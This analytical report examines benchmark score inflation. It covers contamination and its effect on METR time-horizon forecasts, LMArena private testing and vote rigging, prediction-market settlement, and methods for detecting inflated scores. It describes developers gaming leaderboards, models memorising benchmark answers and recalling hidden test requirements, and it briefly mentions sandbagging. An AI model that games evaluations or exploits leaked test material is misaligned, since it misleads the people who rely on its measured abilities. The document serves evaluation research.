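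The formula does not correct for systematic bias. If contamination adds 5 points to every model's score, the gaps between models stay the same and the formula still gives the right share of each lead, but every score is 5 points too high. Bias that differs between models can also make the share wrong. If the developers with the strongest models also tune hardest, so that ability and error have a correlation of 0.5, the real share of a lead drops from 80% to 71% with the same standard deviations of 8 and 4.

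The formula can fail altogether when errors are very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. If the tail is long enough, raising the measure can be useless for the true goal (the weak form of the law) or harm it (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

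Memorised benchmarks are a plausible source of such errors. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 10 are good enough to score above 90% without memorising the answers. Another 20 are mediocre but score above 90% because they have memorised them. Two-thirds of the models above 90% are therefore mediocre. Taking a fixed percentage off each lead would underrate the 10 good models and still greatly overrate the other 20.

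### What inflation does to a time-horizon forecast

Fitting a trend to many models' scores averages out much of the luck in individual scores, but not any inflation they share. The effect on a forecast depends on whether that inflation is constant or growing.

Suppose every published horizon is k times too long. The published trend is then ahead of the true one by log2 k doublings. With a doubling time of D, the published horizon will reach any given length too early by:

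date shift = D × log2 k

If the inflation factor k is 2 and the doubling time D is 4 months, the shift is 4 months. If k is 1.5, the shift is 2.3 months. The same inflation causes a larger shift when progress is slower. If D is 7 months and k is 2, the shift is 7 months.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 4 months, this would shift a forecast by just under 5 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

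Growing inflation changes the slope of the trend. If the published horizon is the true horizon multiplied by a factor that itself doubles at a steady rate, the numbers of doublings per month add up:

1/D(observed) = 1/D(true) + 1/D(inflation)

Suppose the published horizon doubles every 4 months and the inflation factor doubles every 12 months. Then 1/D(true) = 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, so the true horizon doubles every 6 months. In one year, the published horizon grows eightfold while the true horizon grows fourfold.

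The table applies this to a forecaster who starts from a published horizon of 12 hours and an observed doubling time of 4 months. In the last row, the 12-hour figure is accurate today and inflation begins only after that.

| Inflation | Months until the true horizon is 167 hours (a working month) | Months until it is 2,000 hours (about a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 30 |
| Constant factor of 2 | 19 | 34 |
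| Doubling every 12 months | 23 | 44 |

Constant inflation delays both milestones by 4 months. Growing inflation delays the nearer milestone by about 8 months and the further one by about 15, so it is a bigger problem for long-range forecasts.

METR's chart can't show which row is correct, because the published horizons would lie on the same straight line in all three cases. A close fit to that line is therefore no evidence against growing inflation. A forecaster needs to compare the scores with something outside the benchmark, such as a held-out test or records of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam believes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. If optimisation is the cause, that would support the last row.

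A new kind of training can also cause one-time inflation by lengthening the published horizons without improving ability outside the test. The trend looks steeper for a while and then returns to its old rate. Anyone who extended the steeper trend would have mistaken a one-time gain for a lasting acceleration.

A burst of real progress can mislead forecasters in the same way. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on TH1.1, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because a company can't then keep increasing its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its whole computing budget. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time reported second-hand for METR's new suite in November 2026 was about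 the same, so there was no clear sign of the slowdown by then.

### Is METR's horizon easy to move?

Some critics believe that a developer could raise its time horizon on METR's chart fairly easily. During 2025 the best published horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five, but the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Most of those tasks came from HCAST, and their descriptions were public. Many involved machine-learning engineering or were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system. A developer could generate similar exercises or buy them from a training-data company, then train its model on them, and passing one or two more tasks would lengthen the horizon.

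The critics are right that each task counts for a lot. Memorising a few could decide which model holds the record, but by a rough calculation it could not have produced most of the growth in 2025. Going from one hour to four takes two doublings of the horizon. If the 14 tasks in that range were spread evenly over it, there would be seven for each doubling, and each extra pass would lengthen the horizon by about 10%. Two memorised tasks would raise a two-hour horizon to about 2 hours 26 minutes. To fake the growth from one hour to four, a developer would need extra passes on all 14.

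Training on whole categories of task could have a larger effect, because a model that improves at machine-learning engineering may pass many of the tasks at once. METR's recalculation without the public tasks can reveal that a model has memorised published solutions, but it would not necessarily detect this broader training, because the published descriptions also cover tasks whose contents METR keeps private. Hiding the descriptions would help only a little, since AI companies have good reasons to train models in machine-learning engineering whether or not METR tests it.

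Those reasons also support a reply to the critics. Customers pay for software engineering, and AI companies want help with their own research. If a company trains its model on such work and the model gets better at it, the longer horizon reflects real progress. Even the critics accept that companies probably have motives other than doing well on METR's chart.

How well this reply works depends on what the forecaster ultimately wants to predict. Suppose training on machine-learning exercises raises a model's benchmark score by 20 points, its success rate on new engineering tasks from real companies by 16 points, and its success rate at choosing research directions by 4 points. Someone forecasting when AI will do machine-learning engineering should treat 4 of the 20 points as inflation, while someone forecasting when AI will choose research directions well should treat 16 as inflation.

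The reply is therefore strongest when a gain carries over to unfamiliar tasks of the same kind and those tasks make up most of the work in the long-run question. It is weaker for a question about automating research as a whole. If engineering took 60% of a researcher's time and AI could do all of it instantly, the other 40% would still limit the speed-up to 2.5 times. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Engineering skill does not seem to have been enough for that kind of work.

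Specialised training may also make older data less useful to forecasters. A few years ago, a model that improved at software tests had probably improved at many other things too, because developers relied more on general training. Forecasters who judge from those older models how useful an AI with a given horizon will be may expect too much of a newer model trained mainly on gradable tasks. On this evidence, the growth in METR's horizons is mostly a real improvement in the kinds of work METR tests, but it probably overstates the improvement in research ability.

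### Pressures that lower scores

A score can also be too low. One cause is weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model to show what it can do, as with the harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every move. Faulty tasks can also lower scores. When METR prepared TH1.1, it generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring programs had errors, or models could easily cheat on them (METR, 2026). Confusing instructions lower scores, easy cheating raises them, and scoring errors can do either.

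A developer's caution about dangerous skills can also lower a score. On the original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none at tasks of two to four hours, and its fitted horizon was 59 minutes. The longer group seems to have contained only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity exercises. One of METR's critics suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in computer hacking. Six tasks are too few to confirm this, but if it is true, the published horizon understated the model's ability at ordinary software work. Unlike sandbagging, such caution doesn't require an intention to do badly on a test.

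A forecaster can combine these pressures by multiplying their effects on the horizon. If training on similar tasks makes the published horizon 50% too long, and a poor harness cuts it by a third, the two effects cancel out (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). If METR then fixed the harness, the published horizon would rise by 50% without any change in the model. At a doubling time of 4 months, that would look like 2.3 months of progress.

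## Leaderboards that settle bets

Some prediction markets let people bet on which company has the best AI model. They settle the bets using the rankings on Arena (launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later called LMArena), a website where visitors compare replies from two models without knowing which model wrote which. A market closes every month, so forecasters get answers faster than they do from METR. But the bets give people outside the AI companies a financial reason to want a particular ranking, and the rankings are based on comparisons made by ordinary visitors to the site.

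### What the bets pay on

Two exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, run these monthly markets. The figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to a trading volume of about $202 million on Polymarket and about $12 million on Kalshi from August 2025 to October 2026. Polymarket's volume peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and was $4 million in October 2026. Volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, so traders had less than these totals at risk.

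The exchanges ask slightly different questions, as their rules for December 2026 show:

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Traders choose | A company | A named model |
| Time of the check on 31 December | Noon, New York time | 10 a.m., New York time |
| First criterion | Rank | Rank (UB) |
| If models tie | Higher score, then alphabetical order of companies | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |

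Both use the ranking without style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting that may sway voters. Rank (UB) puts a model first unless another is ahead by more than the margin of error. Several models can therefore share first place, and the tie-break then settles the bet on a difference too small for the votes to establish.

Betting on a model is riskier than betting on a company. In one snapshot of Kalshi's February 2026 market, reproduced in Solflare's *What will be the top AI model this month?*, traders gave claude-opus-4-6-thinking a 73% chance and claude-opus-4-6 a 10% chance, but claude-opus-4-6 won. A bet on Anthropic at Polymarket would have paid out either way. In October 2026 Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models listed on Kalshi finished first.

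The rules also change over time. In October 2025 Polymarket used the highest score to determine the winner, without considering rank, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*.

No formal dispute over any of these AI markets is publicly known. If one arose on Polymarket, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA could vote on the answer. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one in five disputes. Kalshi reviews contested outcomes itself, and its contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, exclude any revision LMArena makes after the market expires.

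### How votes become ratings

A visitor to LMArena types a request, reads two anonymous replies and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two ratings. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the formula is:

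P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B. A computer adjusts all the ratings together until they make the actual votes as likely as possible. On 24 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points, and its sister model Argon had 1,528. The formula gives Carbon a 51.6% chance of winning a comparison between them. A lead of 100 points would give it a 64% chance.

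The formula uses only the gaps between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any of the predictions. A market on which model ranks first could settle the same way whether the leading models had all improved enormously or hardly at all, so it is of limited use for long-run questions.

Small leads take many votes to establish. If a model wins about half of n comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is 0.5 / √n. Near 50%, one rating point changes the win rate by about 0.14 percentage points, so the standard error of the rating is roughly 347 / √n points, ignoring ties and errors in the opponents' ratings. This is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum LMArena requires before it lists a model, and about 6 points after 3,000.

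The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly, using their results against shared opponents, but only if conditions stay the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. Tom would probably beat Ronald at chess, but these results can't predict a tennis match between them. On LMArena, the share of requests in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Meanwhile, the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, without announcing it, so their ratings were based on older requests. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through such a shift changed the final ranking.

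### The best of 27 versions

The same study examined LMArena's pre-release testing. A developer could enter several versions of a model under code names, see all their scores and then release one. LMArena published a score only for the released model.

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million comparisons with 5,800 they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for images. They found no private versions from universities. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

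Suppose all 27 versions were equally good. The chance that every score is less than x standard errors too high is Φ(x)^27, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single score. Setting this equal to one half gives:

Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, so x ≈ 1.95

Half the time, then, the best score is at least 1.95 standard errors too high. The average error is slightly larger, at 2.0. In rating points, it depends on the number of votes for each version:

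| Equally good versions tested | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

With 1,000 votes each, the luckiest of 27 versions would usually rank above a rival's only entry that was really 15 points better.

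LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues suggested much more, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while their detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that these figures came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The objection is reasonable, since a gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and 50 points from 20 requires about 27.

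Real versions differ in quality, however. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is 11, the best of 27 will score about 46 points above the average version. About 35 of those points reflect a real difference and 11 are luck, by the formula for how much of a lead is real. LMArena argues that finding the best version this way is good for everyone. But the 35 points measure only how much voters prefer that version, which may be friendlier or format its answers more neatly without being more capable.

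Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. But a developer who can keep the higher score still benefits from that noise.

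LMArena's better argument is that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and the site pools those votes with 2,000 new ones, the error falls to about 7 points. But a bet can settle before the new votes arrive, and the rules that DeFi Rate summarises do not exclude models with preliminary scores.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public response did not address developers' freedom to pick their best result and keep the others secret. The site's April 2026 policy (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026) still lets developers test several versions privately, but marks such a model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a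 time. LMArena adopted neither proposal. It also sells evaluations to AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to keep them happy.

### Tuning a model to please voters

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1,417 on LMArena. The version people could download was a different one.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. In them, the model wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Meta answered that it experiments with many versions and had optimised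 this one for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name.

LMArena then tested the downloadable version, and AINews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of the 101 then on Epoch's capabilities index. The two versions' results on LMArena are the clearest evidence of inflation, because they compare models from the same family on the same test. Yann LeCun later admitted that the team had fudged some results, which fits this evidence, though he was talking about a wider set of benchmarks.

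LMArena now removes a model tested before release if it differs from the public version. But if a model with an inflated score led when Kalshi checked the leaderboard, and LMArena removed it the next day, Kalshi would still pay the people who had bet on it.

A developer can also train on the kinds of requests that LMArena's visitors make. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one model, with LMArena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture. They tested the copies against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The win rate was 23.5% with no LMArena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

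LMArena objected that an AI judge, not people, had scored ArenaHard, so the experiment was not evidence about the live ranking. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but it was measured on models that other developers trained for many purposes. It might be weaker for a model trained specifically on LMArena's data. The flat MMLU score doesn't prove that the training was useless, since a model can become more helpful without knowing more facts. The experiment does show that a model can gain a lot on one test without improving on another.

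In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month, so developers who receive more of the data can prepare better. The study estimated that OpenAI and Google had received about 20% and 19% of the data.

### Rigged votes

People could also change the ranking by voting dishonestly. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) studied this with about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's position. This is plausible because leading models are often only a few points apart. The paper also tested several defences and concluded that LMArena needed stronger ones.

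Arena's main public safeguard is to hide the models' names until after the vote. In its 2026 policy, it also mentions protecting the leaderboard's integrity by adjusting how often models appear. It does not explain there or in its FAQ how it detects rigged votes, so outsiders can't judge how well its defences work.

### Bettors and insiders

Betting probably adds little to the commercial pressure on AI companies to rank highly. The November 2026 markets had a combined volume of about $1.95 million by 24 November, a small sum for a large AI developer. But betting gives people outside those companies a new incentive to manipulate the rankings. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post by Castle, which sells bot protection, argues that a trader with no connection to a model could profit by inflating its ranking. The argument is reasonable, but there is no public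 evidence that anyone has rigged LMArena's votes to win a bet.

There is more evidence that people bet on inside knowledge, though it comes from markets that don't involve AI rankings. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud, alleging that he used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The information was about Google's search trends, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

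Other suspicious bets were about when companies would release their models. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Good timing alone does not prove that the traders had inside information. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI dismissed an employee over insider trades, but does not specify which bets the employee made.

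Employees of AI companies could have a similar advantage in the markets on the best model. LMArena privately tells developers how their unreleased models scored, so an employee may know that a likely winner is about to appear. Kalshi's rules for a related market, reproduced in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, ban trading by LMArena's staff and by anyone with important non-public information. Insider trading would be unfair to other traders, but it would not change the ranking and could make the market's prices more accurate. Rigged votes would change the ranking and mislead anyone using it to compare models, whether or not they had placed a bet.

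## Testing whether a score is inflated

The inflation in Llama 4's score became apparent because LMArena could test two versions of the model under the same conditions. Evaluators usually have one model and one published score, so they need something to compare the score with. They can write a new test of the same kind, look at benchmarks that developers don't advertise, inspect the tasks and what the model has memorised of them, or rerun the original test. These methods detect different kinds of inflation, and none detects every kind.

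### Rebuilding the test from scratch

If a model has memorised the answers to a test, it should do worse on a new test of the same difficulty. In 2019 Recht and colleagues made new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures, and measured how far image classifiers' scores fell. Their work inspired *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which does the same for GSM8k, a benchmark of primary-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

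The hard part of writing a replacement test is matching the original's difficulty. Human writers wrote all of the problems in GSM1k, the replacement for GSM8k. They saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Because language models do worse with large numbers, the researchers also dropped problems until the answers in the two tests were of similar size. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

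The researchers checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would have given 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older models that the researchers considered free of contamination, did about equally well on both tests.

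A control of this kind, whether a model or a group of people, makes it possible to separate inflation from a change in difficulty:

I ≈ (S_old − S_new) − (C_old − C_new)

Suppose a model's score falls from 85% on an old test to 75% on a new one, while the score of a control that cannot have seen the old answers falls from 70% to 66%. The new test seems to be about 4 points harder, so about 6 points of the model's drop are inflation. The control should have a score close to the model's, because a harder test lowers scores near 0% or 100% by less than scores in the middle.

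Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Phi and Mistral models of nearly every size did worse on the new problems, but the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models did about as well on both tests. Even the affected models had real ability. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues also found that models more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

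The leading models may have avoided inflated scores because their developers removed the test from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation and the company is unlikely to have removed the test for that model alone. If they are right, the result is less reassuring for harder benchmarks. Primary-school maths was easy for the best models by 2024, but a memorised answer could still help them on a problem they can't yet solve.

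Small drops can also be due to chance. A score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference between scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A single model could therefore drop by 3 points by chance. The same drop across a family of models would be much better evidence of inflation.

### Altering existing tasks

Changing old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported a test of two models on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. The original tasks should be fairly resistant to contamination because, according to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote them from scratch and never added them to the public projects they concern.

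Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original DeepSWE tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper concludes that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. But an extra requirement can make a task harder for any model, and the comparison had no control to show how much harder. If the changes made the tasks 13 points harder, inflation would explain little of either drop. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 89 tasks. A model trained before DeepSWE came out would make a good control.

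Kimi stayed ahead of DeepSeek on the altered tasks, though its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested many more models on paraphrased benchmark questions and found the same pattern. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A forecaster can therefore trust a benchmark's ranking more than its percentages. But a stable ranking doesn't show that inflation is low, since all the models' scores may be inflated.

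A trend line can't reveal whether inflation is growing, but rebuilding the test more than once would help detect it. If the best models score 4 points lower on a fresh version than on the original one year, and 4 points lower on another fresh version the next, inflation is roughly constant and has little effect on the trend. If the gap grows from 4 points to 8, the increase accounts for 4 points of that year's apparent progress.

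The new test also has to stay secret. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95%. To test closed models before then, they had to send the problems to the models' developers. They thought the developers were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept back a few extra ones in case they did.

The main weakness of this method is that it doesn't detect training on similar tasks. A developer who buys thousands of primary-school maths problems and trains a model on them will raise its scores on GSM8k and GSM1k alike. Both scores will then be too high for a forecaster who wants to measure maths ability in general.

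### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

Developers have more reason to tune their models to benchmarks that they advertise. Ho and colleagues used this to look for inflation across many benchmarks at once:

1. They called a benchmark "optimised-for" if any of eight AI developers had publicly reported a score on it at least once.
2. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. This left nine optimised-for benchmarks, which they compared with ten others.
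3. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, with the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups. They repeated this with different anchors.
4. They averaged the differences between the two estimates.

Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks. The researchers describe this as a sixth of a year of progress, but at their rate of 0.55 units a year it is slightly over a fifth, or 2.6 months. Their formula for converting capability into METR's time horizon gives a horizon about 1.6 times as long.

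A gap of this size could arise by chance, since any two small groups of benchmarks will give slightly different results. For each anchor, the researchers randomly split the other benchmarks 100 times and measured the gap each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.

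The test could have missed a lot, however. Its power, meaning its chance of detecting inflation that really exists, can be estimated roughly from the average p-value. If the random gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero and only gaps in the suspected direction count, a p-value of 0.22 puts the real gap 0.77 standard deviations above zero:

standard deviation ≈ 0.12 / 0.77 ≈ 0.16 units

gap needed for p = 0.05 ≈ 1.64 × 0.16 ≈ 0.26 units

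A measured gap would have to exceed five months of progress to be statistically significant. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true gap would have to be about 0.39 units, or more than eight months. The measured gap of 0.12 units therefore gives little reason to rule out inflation of three or four months. It is better evidence against very large inflation, because a true gap of a year would almost certainly have produced a much larger measured gap.

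The definition of "optimised-for" also makes inflation harder to detect. If one developer reports a single score on a benchmark, it counts as optimised-for for all models, including those from companies that ignored it. Even the developer that reported the score may not have tuned its model to the test. Training on similar tasks can also raise scores on benchmarks that no developer reports. For instance, the researchers class SWE-bench Verified as optimised-for but not GSO-Bench, which tests whether models can make software run faster. Training in software engineering could raise both scores and leave no gap between them.

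The comparison excluded some of the scores most likely to be inflated. The 2024 cut-off removed GSM8k and other old benchmarks whose answers have been public for years. The researchers also avoided models that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, including the many specialised harnesses for SWE-bench Verified. Leaving these out made the capability estimates more representative.

Applying the test to each developer separately would make it more precise. Suppose company A reports a benchmark and company B does not. If A's models score 5 points higher on it than expected from their other results, and B's score only 1 point higher, A may have tuned its models to the test. It may also have chosen to report that benchmark because its models happened to be good at it.

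### Auditing the tasks

An audit checks whether a benchmark's scoring is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had created two years earlier. The benchmark has 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. For each fault, a model receives a description and the code, writes a repair, and passes if the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests.

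The auditors chose 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description didn't mention. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.
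- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The auditors deliberately looked at tasks that models failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If the other tasks were sound, a model without inside information would struggle to score above 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this ceiling may explain part of the slowdown.

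Leaked answers have the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1, a detail the model had apparently learned from the release notes.

Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%, and 31 of those passes are on the 82 faulty tasks because of leaked details. Without those 31 passes, its score falls to 369 out of 500, or 74%. Excluding the faulty tasks as well raises it to 369 out of 418, or 88%. The leaks would inflate the published score by 6 points, but it would still be too low overall because the faulty tasks lower it by more. Some of the other 369 passes may also have depended on leaked answers, so the model's real ability could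 be below 88%.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers per task judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

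Some of these faults raise scores. If a test checks only part of the requested feature, a model can pass with an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Weak tests can't explain all of the passes on broken tasks. If 34.1% of tasks are broken, 65.9% are sound, yet the best model passed 80.3%, so at least 14% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that it passed. Even if it passed every task with weak tests, that leaves about 5% of the benchmark where it passed despite some other fault, such as a hidden requirement. The agents' lower figures leave about 4%. The model may have guessed the requirement or remembered the original repair, or the reviewers may have labelled some sound tasks as broken. OpenAI did find contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

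An audit takes many hours of expert work and requires access to the tasks, the tests and, preferably, a record of models' attempts. Even flawless tasks can have leaked, so auditors also need to test how much of the material the models have memorised.

### Looking for leaked answers

For its February audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the official fix and could try different approaches over 15 turns. A second program checked that its prompts had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini reproduced parts of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this had added to their scores.

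*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tried to measure leakage. It tested base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model reproduced all of it, including the options and the official answer. One model copied a spelling mistake, "examble", from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

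Across 20 benchmarks, the results for the four models were very different. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8k. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 1%. The researchers then recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Published-style average | Average with no credit for leaked questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
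| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the method gives a model no credit for leaked questions, even those it could have solved anyway, so it can greatly overstate the inflation. On GSM8k, it cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, and ERNIE answered about 86% of those correctly (17.2 / 19.9). If it would have done equally well on the leaked questions without having seen them, its true score would be about 86%, and the inflation would be 5 points instead of 74. The inflation may be more than 5 points, because the strict matching rule misses questions that a model remembers only in part, and some of those may be among the 19.9%.

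*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) showed that training on public test sets can give a weak model strong leaderboard scores even if it generalises poorly. The experiments used versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

A finished assistant may reveal in its reasoning what it remembers. In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and the tests that score its work are hidden. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, though the task didn't specify any. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned possible hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3.

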